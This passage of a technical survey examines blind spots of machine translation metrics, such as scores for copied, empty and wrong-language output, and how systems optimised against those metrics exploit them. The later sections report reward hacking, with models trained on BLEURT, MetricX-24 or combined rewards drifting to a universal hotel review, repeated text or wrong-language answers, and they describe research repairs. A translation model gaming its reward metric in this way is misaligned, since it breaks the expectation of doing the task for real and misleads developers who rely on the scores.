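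COMETKiwi avoided this trade-off in 2022, when it detected copied sentences and still scored 0.780 on titles, while Cross-QE did badly on both untranslated text (−0.246) and titles (0.320). The task is much easier with a reference, which shows which words the human translator left untranslated. chrF scored 0.960 simply by matching characters.

### Empty and mixed-language output

Copied source text is one of several kinds of output that strong systems rarely produce. *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) collected translations of low to medium quality so that developers could see how metrics score them alongside output from the strong systems in the WMT competition. One competing system returned some empty strings, and the scores for these varied widely between metrics.

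Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024), in *MSLC24*, followed up with a more systematic test. They selected longer passages, phrases, single words, and punctuation marks or other characters, using ten of each for English into German and Spanish and five of each for Japanese into Chinese. In one test, they gave the metrics an empty candidate with a real source and reference. In the other, they paired a candidate containing text with an empty source and reference, as if a system had produced text from no input.

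BLEU, chrF and BERTScore gave every item in both tests a zero. COMET-22 gave empty candidates lower scores as the missing text got longer, which is reasonable because longer omissions are worse errors. But XCOMET and the hybrid metric MetricX-24 gave empty candidates middling to high scores. When the source and reference were empty, MetricX-24 scored some of the invented text higher than any translation of the WMT news texts. GEMBA-ESA, a prompted large language model, usually gave the lowest possible score but occasionally gave the highest.

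In 2024, the WMT organisers used two learned metrics, MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL, to decide which translation systems human annotators would evaluate. Knowles and colleagues point out that if a metric scores empty or invented output too highly, annotators could end up evaluating a poor system instead of a better one.

MSLC24 also includes passages that mix languages. In the German set, Knowles and colleagues replaced parts of a Spanish translation with German, while keeping the text understandable to someone who knows both languages. The Japanese–Chinese set comes closer to partial copying, because some of the words inserted into the Chinese are Japanese, the source language. A mixed text like this keeps its meaning but is only partly usable, so its score should fall between those of a full translation and a text entirely in the wrong language. *Remedy-R* (2025) later reported a stress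 test that used MSLC24 and included copied sources, which XCOMET scored at 82%.

Another part of MSLC24 uses translation models saved at different stages of training, ranging from nearly useless to fairly good. XCOMET gave all the weak models similar, very low scores, while chrF separated them clearly. The medium-sized version of PrismRef, another learned metric, scored the worst English–German system above some better ones. A team building a first system for a language with little training data would therefore learn more from chrF than from XCOMET, even though XCOMET is much better at comparing strong systems. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) extended the tests of weak, empty and mixed-language output, mainly for Japanese and Chinese.

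### Checking the language separately

Developers can catch many of these cases without changing the metric. Empty candidates are easy to detect, and Knowles and colleagues note that every metric could treat them as a special case, although many do not. A string comparison between the candidate and the source catches exact copies but misses copies in which the system changed a word or two.

A language identifier, a program that recognises the language of a text, can catch near-copies as well. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, multiplies each metric's score by the confidence of the identifier GlotLID that the candidate is in the target language:

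$$\text{adjusted score} = M \cdot p(\text{target language} \mid \text{candidate})$$

The method is meant to catch translations into the wrong language, but it also catches copied source text, which is in the wrong language too. In the vector example, suppose the identifier is 2% confident that the copy is in English and 95% confident that the translation is. The copy's score falls from 1 to 0.02, while the translation's falls only from 0.44 to 0.42. The method requires a metric whose scores start at zero and rise with quality, so MetricX's penalty scores would first have to be reversed.

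A candidate made up mostly of names or a title contains little evidence of its language, so the identifier may misclassify it and a correct copy could lose most of its score. The adjustment also barely penalizes a single untranslated word, because the rest of the sentence is in the right language.

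## Translations in the wrong language

A system can produce a fluent, accurate translation in the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Translation researchers call this off-target translation. *OLA* (2026), a study of how language models choose the language of their replies, describes it as part of a wider problem called language confusion, which can affect a whole response, a sentence or a single word. Off-target translation is harder for a metric to detect than copied source text because the output differs from the source, has the right meaning and may share many words with the reference.

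### Catalan for Spanish

ACES tests wrong-language output with 2,000 pairs of candidate translations based on FLORES-200, a dataset of the same sentences translated into about 200 languages. The correct candidate is a machine translation into the requested language, and the incorrect one is the human translation of the same sentence into a similar language. Amrhein and colleagues matched Spanish with Catalan, Czech with Polish, and Hindi with Marathi, using each language once as the target and once as the wrong language. The source is English, except when the target is Marathi, where it is French.

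In one item, the English source is "Cell comes from the Latin word cella which means small room."

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reference (Spanish) | El término célula deriva de la palabra latina cella, que quiere decir «cuarto pequeño». |
| Correct translation (Spanish) | La célula viene de la palabra latina cella que significa habitación pequeña. |
| Incorrect translation (Catalan) | Cèl·lula ve de la paraula llatina cella, que vol dir habitació petita. |

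Both candidates have 12 words. Seven of the Spanish words match the reference, but only four of the Catalan ones do ("de", "la", "cella" and "que"), so BLEU ranks this pair correctly. The next table shows the results for the whole test in 2022.

| Metric | Compares the candidate with | Tau | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Reference | 0.691 | 85% |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.661 | 83% |
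| BERTScore | Reference | 0.563 | 78% |
| BLEURT-20 | Reference | 0.533 | 77% |
| COMET-20 | Source and reference | 0.033 | 52% |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | −0.318 | 34% |
| COMETKiwi | Source | −0.359 | 32% |
| COMET-QE | Source | −0.505 | 25% |

On ordinary translations, the metrics rank in nearly the reverse of their order on wrong-language translations, with COMET closest to human ratings and BLEU furthest from them. The 2023 metrics showed the same pattern. On wrong-language translations, eBLEU, a variant of BLEU, had a tau of 0.771, while MetricX-23 had −0.486 (Moghe et al.).

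### Meaning and language in the encoder

Most multilingual encoders do not take the language of a text as an input. They learn to place sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever language they are in. This lets a metric fine-tuned on ratings for a few language pairs score many others, but it also puts a Catalan sentence close to a Spanish reference with the same meaning.

Newer embedding models also give high scores to text in the wrong script or language. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested language models on writing Indian languages in Latin letters and scored the answers with the embedding model BGE-M3. Native speakers rejected answers with whole paragraphs in the native script, but those answers scored between 0.80 and 0.84, above the 0.790 average of GPT-5.5, the best model tested. Native speakers also rejected answers that copied the English text, which scored 1.000.

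If a metric ignored language completely, it would choose the candidate with fewer errors of meaning. Amrhein and colleagues point out that this may well be the human translation in the wrong language, because the machine translation may have lost part of the meaning. Let $e_{\text{machine}}$ and $e_{\text{human}}$ be the points that a metric deducts for errors of meaning in the two candidates, and $\lambda$ the points it deducts for the wrong language. As a rough model, the metric ranks the pair correctly when

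$$e_{\text{machine}} < e_{\text{human}} + \lambda$$

A metric can therefore fail because $\lambda$ is small, or because it is good at finding errors in machine translations.

The encoder's neutrality towards language can't be the only cause, because BERTScore also used a multilingual encoder and ranked 78% of the pairs correctly. Another experiment by Moghe and colleagues suggests that even the encoders of metrics that fail this test retain enough information to pass it. They turned COMET-22 and UniTE into error detectors with the word-matching method from *The Inside Story*, then chose the candidate with fewer passages marked as errors. With UniTE's word vectors, this method chose the right language in 74% of pairs, compared with 33% for UniTE's ordinary score. For COMET-22, the figures were 70% and 54%. The word vectors must differ between Spanish and Catalan, but the metric's last step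 makes little use of the difference.

The 2022 versions of MetricX show how much that last step depends on training. The table compares tau for smaller (XL) and larger (XXL) versions of several metrics.

| Metric | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX, trained on DA ratings (2022) | 0.521 | 0.250 |
| MetricX, trained on DA and MQM ratings (2022) | −0.126 | −0.321 |
| XCOMET (2023) | −0.367 | −0.507 |
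| CometKiwi (2023) | −0.380 | −0.537 |

Adding MQM ratings reduced the share of pairs that MetricX ranked correctly from 76% to 44% for the smaller model and from 62.5% to 34% for the larger. Models of the same size started from the same pretrained mT5 model, so pretraining cannot explain the drop.

MQM training could have raised $e_{\text{machine}}$, since it made MetricX better at finding wrong names and numbers. It could also have lowered $\lambda$, because the MQM ratings probably include little wrong-language output, just as they include little untranslated text. The larger model did worse in all four comparisons, which fits both explanations, because a larger model may find more errors and may also represent different languages more similarly.

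COMET-22 had a tau of −0.318 in 2022 and 0.078 in 2023, when it served as a baseline. The version submitted in 2022 combined a model trained on DA ratings with another trained partly on MQM ratings. The organisers may have run only the DA model in 2023, which could explain the difference.

### Metrics that don't know the target language

COMET-QE and COMETKiwi receive an English sentence and a translation, but not the language the user wanted. Their input is therefore the same whether the correct translation is the Spanish one or the Catalan one. Amrhein and colleagues acknowledge that a reference-free metric with no way to specify the target language could not solve the task if both candidates were human translations. Because the correct candidate is a machine translation, they expected such metrics to choose the human translation, which is in the wrong language.

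MetricX-23-QE ranked only 15% of the pairs correctly, which may partly reflect its ability to detect errors in machine translations. Low scores on this test are therefore not evidence that reference-free metrics evaluate translations badly.

A high score can also mislead. XLsimQE, which compares the sentence vectors of source and candidate, had a tau of 0.307 in 2023 without any information about the requested language. One possible reason is that machine translations often follow the source more literally than human ones, which would bring their vectors closer to the source's.

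A lack of information about the target language cannot explain the failures of COMET-22 and MetricX, because they receive a reference translation in that language. Prompted language models can also be given this information, and the GEMBA-ESA prompt names the target language. GEMBA-MQM, a related metric, had a tau of −0.150 but a sensitivity of 0.328, which means it scored the translation in the right language higher on average. Ties probably explain the difference, since tau counts them as errors. COMETKiwi's sensitivity in the same year was −0.767.

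### One system, three languages

A fairer test would compare translations of similar quality. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on the DA version of COMET-22 in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. They used one system from the 2023 WMT competition that had translated the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored each set of translations against the references in all three languages. For comparison, they also scored empty candidates and fluent but unrelated sentences in the right language.

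| Candidate | Russian reference | Ukrainian reference | Chinese reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

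Because all the translations come from one system, they should preserve the meaning about equally well, so most of the drop in the score should be $\lambda$. Answering in Ukrainian instead of Russian lowers the score by 0.056, 14% as much as giving an unrelated Russian sentence. Answering in Russian instead of Ukrainian lowers it by 0.025, or 7% as much. The penalty is much larger for distant languages. Answering in Chinese instead of Russian lowers the score by 0.317, though the Chinese translation still scores higher than an unrelated Russian sentence.

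A smaller penalty for a similar language is partly reasonable, because a Russian speaker may understand some of a Ukrainian text but none of a Chinese one. However, a system that answered every request for Ukrainian in Russian would score only 0.025 lower on average than one that followed the request. The figures from Zouhar and colleagues show that COMET does penalize the wrong language, but too little to be useful for similar languages. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) also warns about this case, though it states that COMET does not penalize the wrong language. The REBEAL results for references in a third language suggest that MetricX-24, a newer metric, has a weakness similar to COMET's.

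### Scores for empty candidates

Zouhar and colleagues also found that COMET-22 gave empty translations average scores between 0.316 and 0.392, although a translation that preserves none of the meaning should get zero under the guidelines for direct assessment. For German into English, COMET-22 scored empty translations slightly higher than fluent but unrelated English sentences (0.353 against 0.334). COMETKiwi did the same by a wider margin (0.537 against 0.447).

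Across eight language pairs, COMET-22 scored an empty string above the system's real translation for 21 of 12,861 sentences, and COMETKiwi did so for 25. These are only about 0.2% of sentences, but the rate was higher for German–English, where COMETKiwi scored 8 of 550 translations below an empty string.

Zouhar and colleagues attribute these scores to training data that probably contained no empty translations. They also argue that the scores should not vary with the source, because an empty translation is equally useless for every sentence. By that standard, even COMET-22's lower scores for empty translations of longer sources are unjustified.

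### How often language models choose the wrong language

Small penalties for the wrong language matter little if systems rarely make this error. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) measured how often it occurs in 12 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The test used 66,000 sentences, 3,000 for each of 22 language pairs, and three prompts. The minimal prompt gave only the language names and the sentence. The second asked for a translation, and the strict prompt also asked the model to output only the target text. The program fastText identified the language of each output, with a confidence threshold of 60%. The table shows the percentage of outputs flagged as wrong-language for eight of the models.

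| Model | Minimal prompt | Request to translate | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b-it | 31.82 | 31.82 | 0.46 |
| t5gemma-xl-xl-prefixlm-it | 25.41 | 19.35 | 14.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.67 | 15.87 | 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 15.22 | 8.08 | 4.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 11.65 | – | 0.37 |
| aya-expanse-32b | 4.93 | 12.47 | 0.60 |
| Tower-Plus-72B | 2.05 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

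The high wrong-language rates probably include many correct translations. With both the minimal prompt and the request to translate, gemma-3-27b-it added explanations to more than 97% of its outputs, and its wrong-language rate was 31.82%, or 7/22. The most likely reason for this rate is that fastText flagged nearly every output for seven of the 22 language pairs, because the explanation was in another language and longer than the translation.

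The strict prompt gives a better estimate because it removes most of the explanations. With this prompt, eight of the 12 models had rates below 1%, and the median was 0.7%. Some of the remaining cases may be fastText errors.

In the samples Qian and Scherrer inspected, wrong-language outputs were mostly in English or the source language. The wrong-language examples in ACES, which use languages similar to the target, therefore represent a less common form of the error, at least for these models. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the English outputs. It decodes the words that a model's intermediate layers would produce during translation and finds mixtures of English and the target language, so an English output could be an intermediate result that the model failed to convert.

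An average over many language pairs can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) found that 99.89% of LLaMAX's translations from English into Turkish were invalid, as were more than 99% of those into Japanese. A translation counted as invalid if its detected language was not the one requested, so these figures include sentences left in English.

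Prompts and language support also affect whether a model translates into the right language. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, adding many spelling errors to a prompt lowered the share of outputs in the right language for every model and language pair. TowerInstruct often failed to produce Ukrainian when translating from Czech, even with an error-free prompt, because it supports neither language well.

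Strong recent models also produce output in the wrong language, though rarely. *The Invisible Gap* lists two English-only failures each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5-flash and none for GPT-5.5, alongside a human evaluation of 72 answers per model.

### Setting the score to zero

Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier and giving a score of zero to every candidate in an unexpected language before averaging. Let $w$ be the share of candidates in the wrong language, $g$ the average score of those in the right language and $b$ the average score of those in the wrong one. A perfect filter changes a system's average as follows:

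$$(1 - w)\, g + w\, b \quad \longrightarrow \quad (1 - w)\, g$$

Suppose a system translates into Russian in 10% of the cases where Ukrainian was requested. With the COMET-22 scores above, $g$ is 0.832 and $b$ is 0.807. Without the filter, the average is 0.8295, so the errors lower it by only 0.0025. With the filter, the average is 0.749, so the errors lower it by 0.083.

But a filter that wrongly flags 1% of correct translations lowers the average by about 0.008, three times the drop the Russian answers cause without a filter. If 0.7% of a system's outputs are in the wrong language and the identifier wrongly flags 0.7% of the correct ones, about half of the zeros go to correct translations. False alarms have little effect on a ranking if they are equally common for all systems, but they could change it if one system uses more foreign names or loan words than another.

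Loan words and names are a common cause of false alarms when a language identifier checks each word separately. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026), which studies whether speech models transcribe in the right language, found apparent violations even in correct human transcripts, partly because of words such as "Kindergarten" and "Versace".

Its alternative is to flag only characters that the requested language does not use. This produces almost no false alarms, apart from borrowed words such as "jalapeño". It would work on the ACES example, since Spanish does not use the "è" in "Cèl·lula" and Catalan does not use the "ñ" in "pequeña". But it would miss an English "hello" in a German text, and it would rarely separate Hindi from Marathi, which share a script.

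A language identifier has more evidence when it checks whole sentences, but *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* cautions that it can easily misidentify short texts. Similar languages make this worse, because a short sentence may be valid in both. *Omnilingual MT* avoids a fixed threshold by multiplying the score by the identifier's confidence, but this would still halve the score of a perfect Spanish translation if the identifier's confidence that it is Spanish were only 50%.

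Dialects and regional variants are also a problem, because a language identifier can only recognise varieties it has a label for. If it has one label for all Portuguese, a Brazilian translation will pass even when the client asked for a European one. Knowles and colleagues added language variants to their 2025 challenge set to test how metrics handle them.

A single decision about the whole output is too crude for mixed text. A correct translation followed by a long English explanation could score zero, while a mostly correct output with one English sentence could pass. TransClean therefore tests methods that extract the translation before scoring. If the whole output is in the wrong language, these methods should return an empty string. The metric then needs a rule for empty strings, because COMET-22 would otherwise score them above 0.3.

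Some researchers remove wrong-language outputs instead of scoring them zero. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* does this, which is reasonable because it compares how well models translate two kinds of sentences. In a ranking of systems, removing these outputs would reward systems for failing to produce the target language. LLaMAX's score for Turkish, for example, would depend only on the 0.11% of sentences that it did translate into Turkish.

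An LLM judge can give wrong-language translations a score of zero without a separate language identifier. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (2025) instructed a judge of grammar and spelling to return 0 for any text not in Luxembourgish, and ran it three times to reduce random variation. This works only if the judge can tell Luxembourgish from German, a closely related language.

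Zouhar and colleagues also suggest checking the results with BLEU or chrF, which requires a reference but takes little compute and does not depend on a language identifier. If a system has a high COMET score and a chrF score near zero, the output is probably in a different script. The check is less reliable for similar languages, since even chrF ranked 15% of the ACES pairs wrongly. Amrhein and colleagues would rather give metrics explicit information about language. A label for the target language would help only if the training data also contained translations that did not match it, because otherwise the metric could ignore the label without making more errors in training.

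## Systems optimised against a metric

Most of the errors in the previous sections are rare in the output of good systems, so a metric that scores them wrongly can still give sensible averages. But when developers use the metric to train a system or choose its output, the search for high scores also turns up bad translations that the metric overrates.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a system's translations contains an error that makes the metric score it above every correct translation. If the system produces one translation per sentence, this affects 0.1% of sentences. If it produces $N$ and outputs the one with the highest score, the affected share is

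$$1 - 0.999^N$$

That is 9.5% for 100 translations and 64% for 1,024. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 translations per sentence in *When is more search useful?*. Training a model on the metric's scores can make the problem worse, because the model becomes more likely to produce the overrated output, until that output is no longer rare.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

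The simplest way to choose by score is reranking, in which a reference-free metric scores each translation separately. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric instead, even though a system translating new text has no reference. The system's own samples stand in for it. If $C$ is the set of candidates, $S$ the set of samples to compare them with and $u$ the metric, MBR decoding outputs

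$$y^* = \arg\max_{h_i \in C} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{h_j \in S} u(h_i, h_j)$$

In practice $C$ and $S$ are often the same samples, so the method chooses the sample most similar to the rest on average. This makes sense if correct content recurs across samples while each error occurs in only a few.

The table uses invented scores to show how optimising against a metric can still go wrong. The first average comes from a metric that barely penalises a wrong year, and the second from one that deducts a further 0.1 when the years differ. Each candidate's score against itself is left out because it is the same for all three.

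| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average | Average with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Green quit the group in 1970. | – | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2. Green left the band in 1980. | 0.86 | – | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 3. In 1970, Green departed from the band. | 0.78 | 0.84 | – | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Two of the three samples have the right year, but the first metric scores the one with the wrong year highest because its wording is closest to the other two. With the deduction, candidate 1 scores highest.

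### Wrong numbers and names

The example is based on a real case from *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022), which used the method to search for COMET's blind spots. Amrhein and Sennrich trained translation models for German to English and English to German, drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences per direction, and used different metrics to select a translation from each set. For a German sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, the translation selected using COMET gave the year as 1980. Another changed the name of Algeria's president from Tebboune to "Tebboene". In most such cases, the majority of the samples had the correct number or name.

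To check this on the whole test set, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a reference. The table gives the match as an F1 score in percent. The last column gives the share of numbers that a manual check found to be genuinely wrong, for both directions together. The metric chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts words. Beam search, the usual method, looks for the translation that the model rates as most probable.

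| Translation | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 | – |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET, trained on DA | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2% |
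| MBR with COMET, trained on MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6% |

Even human translations don't reach 100% because the automatic comparison counts "15:00" for "3 pm" as an error. Using either version of COMET led to more wrong numbers than using the string metrics. The results for names were less consistent, since the DA version did as well as BLEU for translation into English.

The MQM version did very poorly largely because it had no real references. It had to compare flawed samples with each other, which it never did in training. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead let it choose the sample closest to two human translations, its score for numbers rose to 91.4 into English and 86.0 into German.

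### How much each error costs

In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich measured the size of COMET's penalties. They took a human translation, changed one detail and recorded how much its average score against the 100 samples fell. They added, removed or replaced one digit of a number, or replaced the whole number, and made the same kinds of change to the letters of names and ordinary nouns. Averaged over all the changes, the DA version's score fell by 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns.

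Part of this difference is reasonable, because a wrong letter in a noun usually produces a spelling mistake, while a wrong digit produces another valid number. But replacing a whole number also lowered the score by only 0.064 into English and 0.040 into German, compared with 0.320 and 0.347 for replacing a whole noun. The pattern was the same when two human translations replaced the samples, so flawed samples can't be the only cause. In the ACES name and number tests, too, the penalty for such errors was often too small to outweigh differences in wording.

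### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

Errors in numbers and names may be too rare in COMET's training data. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore added about 61,000 translations with such errors to the roughly 640,000 originals. They scored each one at the original translation's standardised human rating minus a fixed penalty. They trained three versions, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the largest penalty worked best. The table shows how much each change lowers the score in that version and in the original DA model.

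| Change | Original COMET | Retrained COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, average | 0.037 | 0.393 |
| Names, average | 0.068 | 0.343 |
| Nouns, average | 0.232 | 0.337 |
| German source copied instead of English translation | 0.593 | 0.306 |
| English source copied instead of German translation | 1.449 | 0.852 |
| Unrelated English sentence | 1.277 | 1.225 |
| Unrelated German sentence | 1.560 | 1.498 |

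The penalty for wrong numbers grew tenfold, and agreement with human rankings of systems stayed about the same. However, the improvement in MBR decoding was modest. The F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for translation into English, which is better than chrF++ but not BLEU, and from 89.1 to 90.2 for translation into German, which is still below both. Replacing a single digit still brought a smaller penalty than replacing a letter in a noun. Adding more synthetic errors did not help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder learns very similar vectors for different numbers during pretraining, and that later training can hardly undo this.

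Retraining also roughly halved the penalty for copied source text. In translation into English, replacing a number in a correct translation now lowers the score by 0.547 on average, but leaving the whole sentence in German lowers it by only 0.306. A likely reason is that a copy has every number and name right. The version with the smallest penalty did not have this problem into English, where a copy lowered the score by 0.778. Fixing one weakness can therefore worsen another, and a developer would notice this only by testing for both.

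### The same hotel review for every sentence

MBR decoding can choose only from what a translation model already produces. Minimum risk training changes the model itself. For each source sentence $x$ with reference $y$, the model generates several candidates $\hat y$, and training minimises their expected loss:

$$\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x) \, \Delta(\hat y, y)$$

The loss $\Delta$ is low when the metric gives the candidate a high score, so training makes high-scoring candidates more probable. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied this training to models that translated between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They trained the models in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned copies on different metrics.

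When Yan and colleagues maximised BLEURT for English-to-German translation, the model began to output a German hotel review. Its two most frequent outputs, which differ only in one capital letter, account for 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences. They praise the hotel's location and helpful staff, with some made-up words such as "hilfehilfsbereit". BLEURT gives this text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a wish for eternal sunshine. Yan and colleagues call it a universal translation because it scores highly against any reference.

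The table shows how much maximising each metric changed the English–German scores. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. BARTScore rates a text by the probability the language model BART assigns to it.

| Metric maximised | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE (reference only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% | +4% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
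| UniTE (reference only) | −32% | −12% | 0% | +3% | +19% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% | −397% |

BLEURT's own score rose while the other metrics' scores fell sharply, so any of the other metrics would have revealed the problem. The same happened in English–Chinese translation. When systems were optimised against BARTScore, German–English output often consisted of the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Language models assign a high probability to such repetition because it is easy to predict.

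The translation data contains many similar hotel reviews, which explains how the model first came to produce one. Training then reinforced that output because BLEURT overrated it. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data has a similar bias.

Optimising against BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English, and COMET and UniTE scores rose along with the BLEURT score. This fits an earlier human evaluation of translation into English in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021). Crowdworkers tended to find that a model trained on BLEURT preserved the meaning better and left out less, even though its BLEU score was lower. Only the reduction in missing content was consistent across datasets. BLEURT-20, the version that Yan and colleagues used, also did well on DEMETR, which tests only translation into English.

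Yan and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to keep some ordinary training, which rewards the model for predicting the words of the reference:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{risk}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{words}}$$

The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6. The other repair is to maximise two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore eliminated the repeated sentences, since a hotel review has few words that match an unrelated reference. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, and raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Yan and colleagues judged these repairs by other metrics, which they acknowledge can't reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

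### Reinforcement learning with MetricX

Recent work mostly trains large language models with reinforcement learning. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several translations of a sentence and each receives a reward $r_k$. Training then makes a translation more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

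In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations to learn from. Lacking references, they chose MetricX-24 as a reference-free reward and reversed its scale so that −25 is the worst score and 0 the best. MetricX-24's developers had trained it partly on synthetic errors, but it still gave −2.36 to a Korean translation when the request was for Chinese, and −3.08 to an English paraphrase of the English source.

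When Liu and colleagues used MetricX-24 as the only reward for training the translation model LLaMAX3-8B, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from about 8% to 92%. They also describe models that repeated or paraphrased the source. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote its translation twice in every output. Liu and colleagues believe that MetricX-24 treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly, because the metric can work with or without a reference and receives all its texts joined together.

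They added two components to the reward. The first is a language check with the identifier GlotLID. The second is word alignment, which uses embeddings to match words in the source with words in the translation. Its score $F$ combines the share of translation words that have a match with the share of source words that do, so both additions and omissions lower it. The full reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \text{MetricX} + 20F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

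The table shows the effect of each component. The two quality scores are averages for translation out of a group of representative languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts word pieces, and XCOMET takes its minimum value whenever the output is in the wrong language. The human references averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
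| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX-24, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

XCOMET gave the highest score to the model trained with the language check alone, which suggested that the check was enough to solve the problem. But the model's spBLEU score was lower than before training, and its translations were much longer than the references because they added content. A developer relying only on learned metrics would have chosen this model. Liu and colleagues therefore used spBLEU to decide how much weight to give word alignment.

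The new components also needed safeguards. Word alignment gives high scores to words copied from the source, and GlotLID often missed translations that mixed two languages. Liu and colleagues added a second program, MaskLID, to remove foreign passages before calculating the reward.

Human raters also saw an improvement from training with the full reward. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The remaining cases were ties.

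### When one reward drowns out another

Combining rewards doesn't always protect against such failures. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained models to produce translations that were both accurate, as measured by BLEURT, and easy to read, as measured by a readability score. After training, a small Llama model answered in English when asked for an easily readable Japanese translation. Its answer scored 0.99 for readability, because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and 0.57 on BLEURT. A real Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

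BLEURT gave the English answer a lower score, but the difference was much smaller than the gain in readability. GRPO adds up the rewards before it calculates the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i / \sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the total. The reward that varies most therefore has the most influence, regardless of its importance.

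Ichihara and colleagues solved this by standardising each reward separately before adding them. They also tried a large penalty for output in the wrong language. The table shows the results for English into Chinese, where the original Llama model failed to produce Chinese in 14.7% of cases. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's output above the original model's.

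| Training | Not in Chinese | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Standardised rewards | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| Standardised rewards with language penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The language penalty alone turned a harmful training run into a useful one. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) had already penalized wrong-language outputs, and outputs that were unusually long or short relative to the source, when training on reference-free scores.

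Rules about the format of an answer can also cause problems. *R1-T1* (2025), which used COMET as a reward, warns that a model may learn to break the required format to avoid the lowest possible score. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) scores a translation only if its format is correct, and then adds 1 to the reward. One version of its reward combines the reference-free COMETKiwi with BLEU. BLEU should usually stop copied or wrong-language text from raising the reward, but it requires references, which Liu and colleagues did not have.

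### Evaluating with a different metric

The problem is harder to spot when a system's translations remain sensible but its score rises more than their quality does. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). They generated 20 samples per sentence with a strong translation model and used MBR decoding to choose among them. From English into Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 under ordinary decoding to 88.4. A gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEURT fell slightly.

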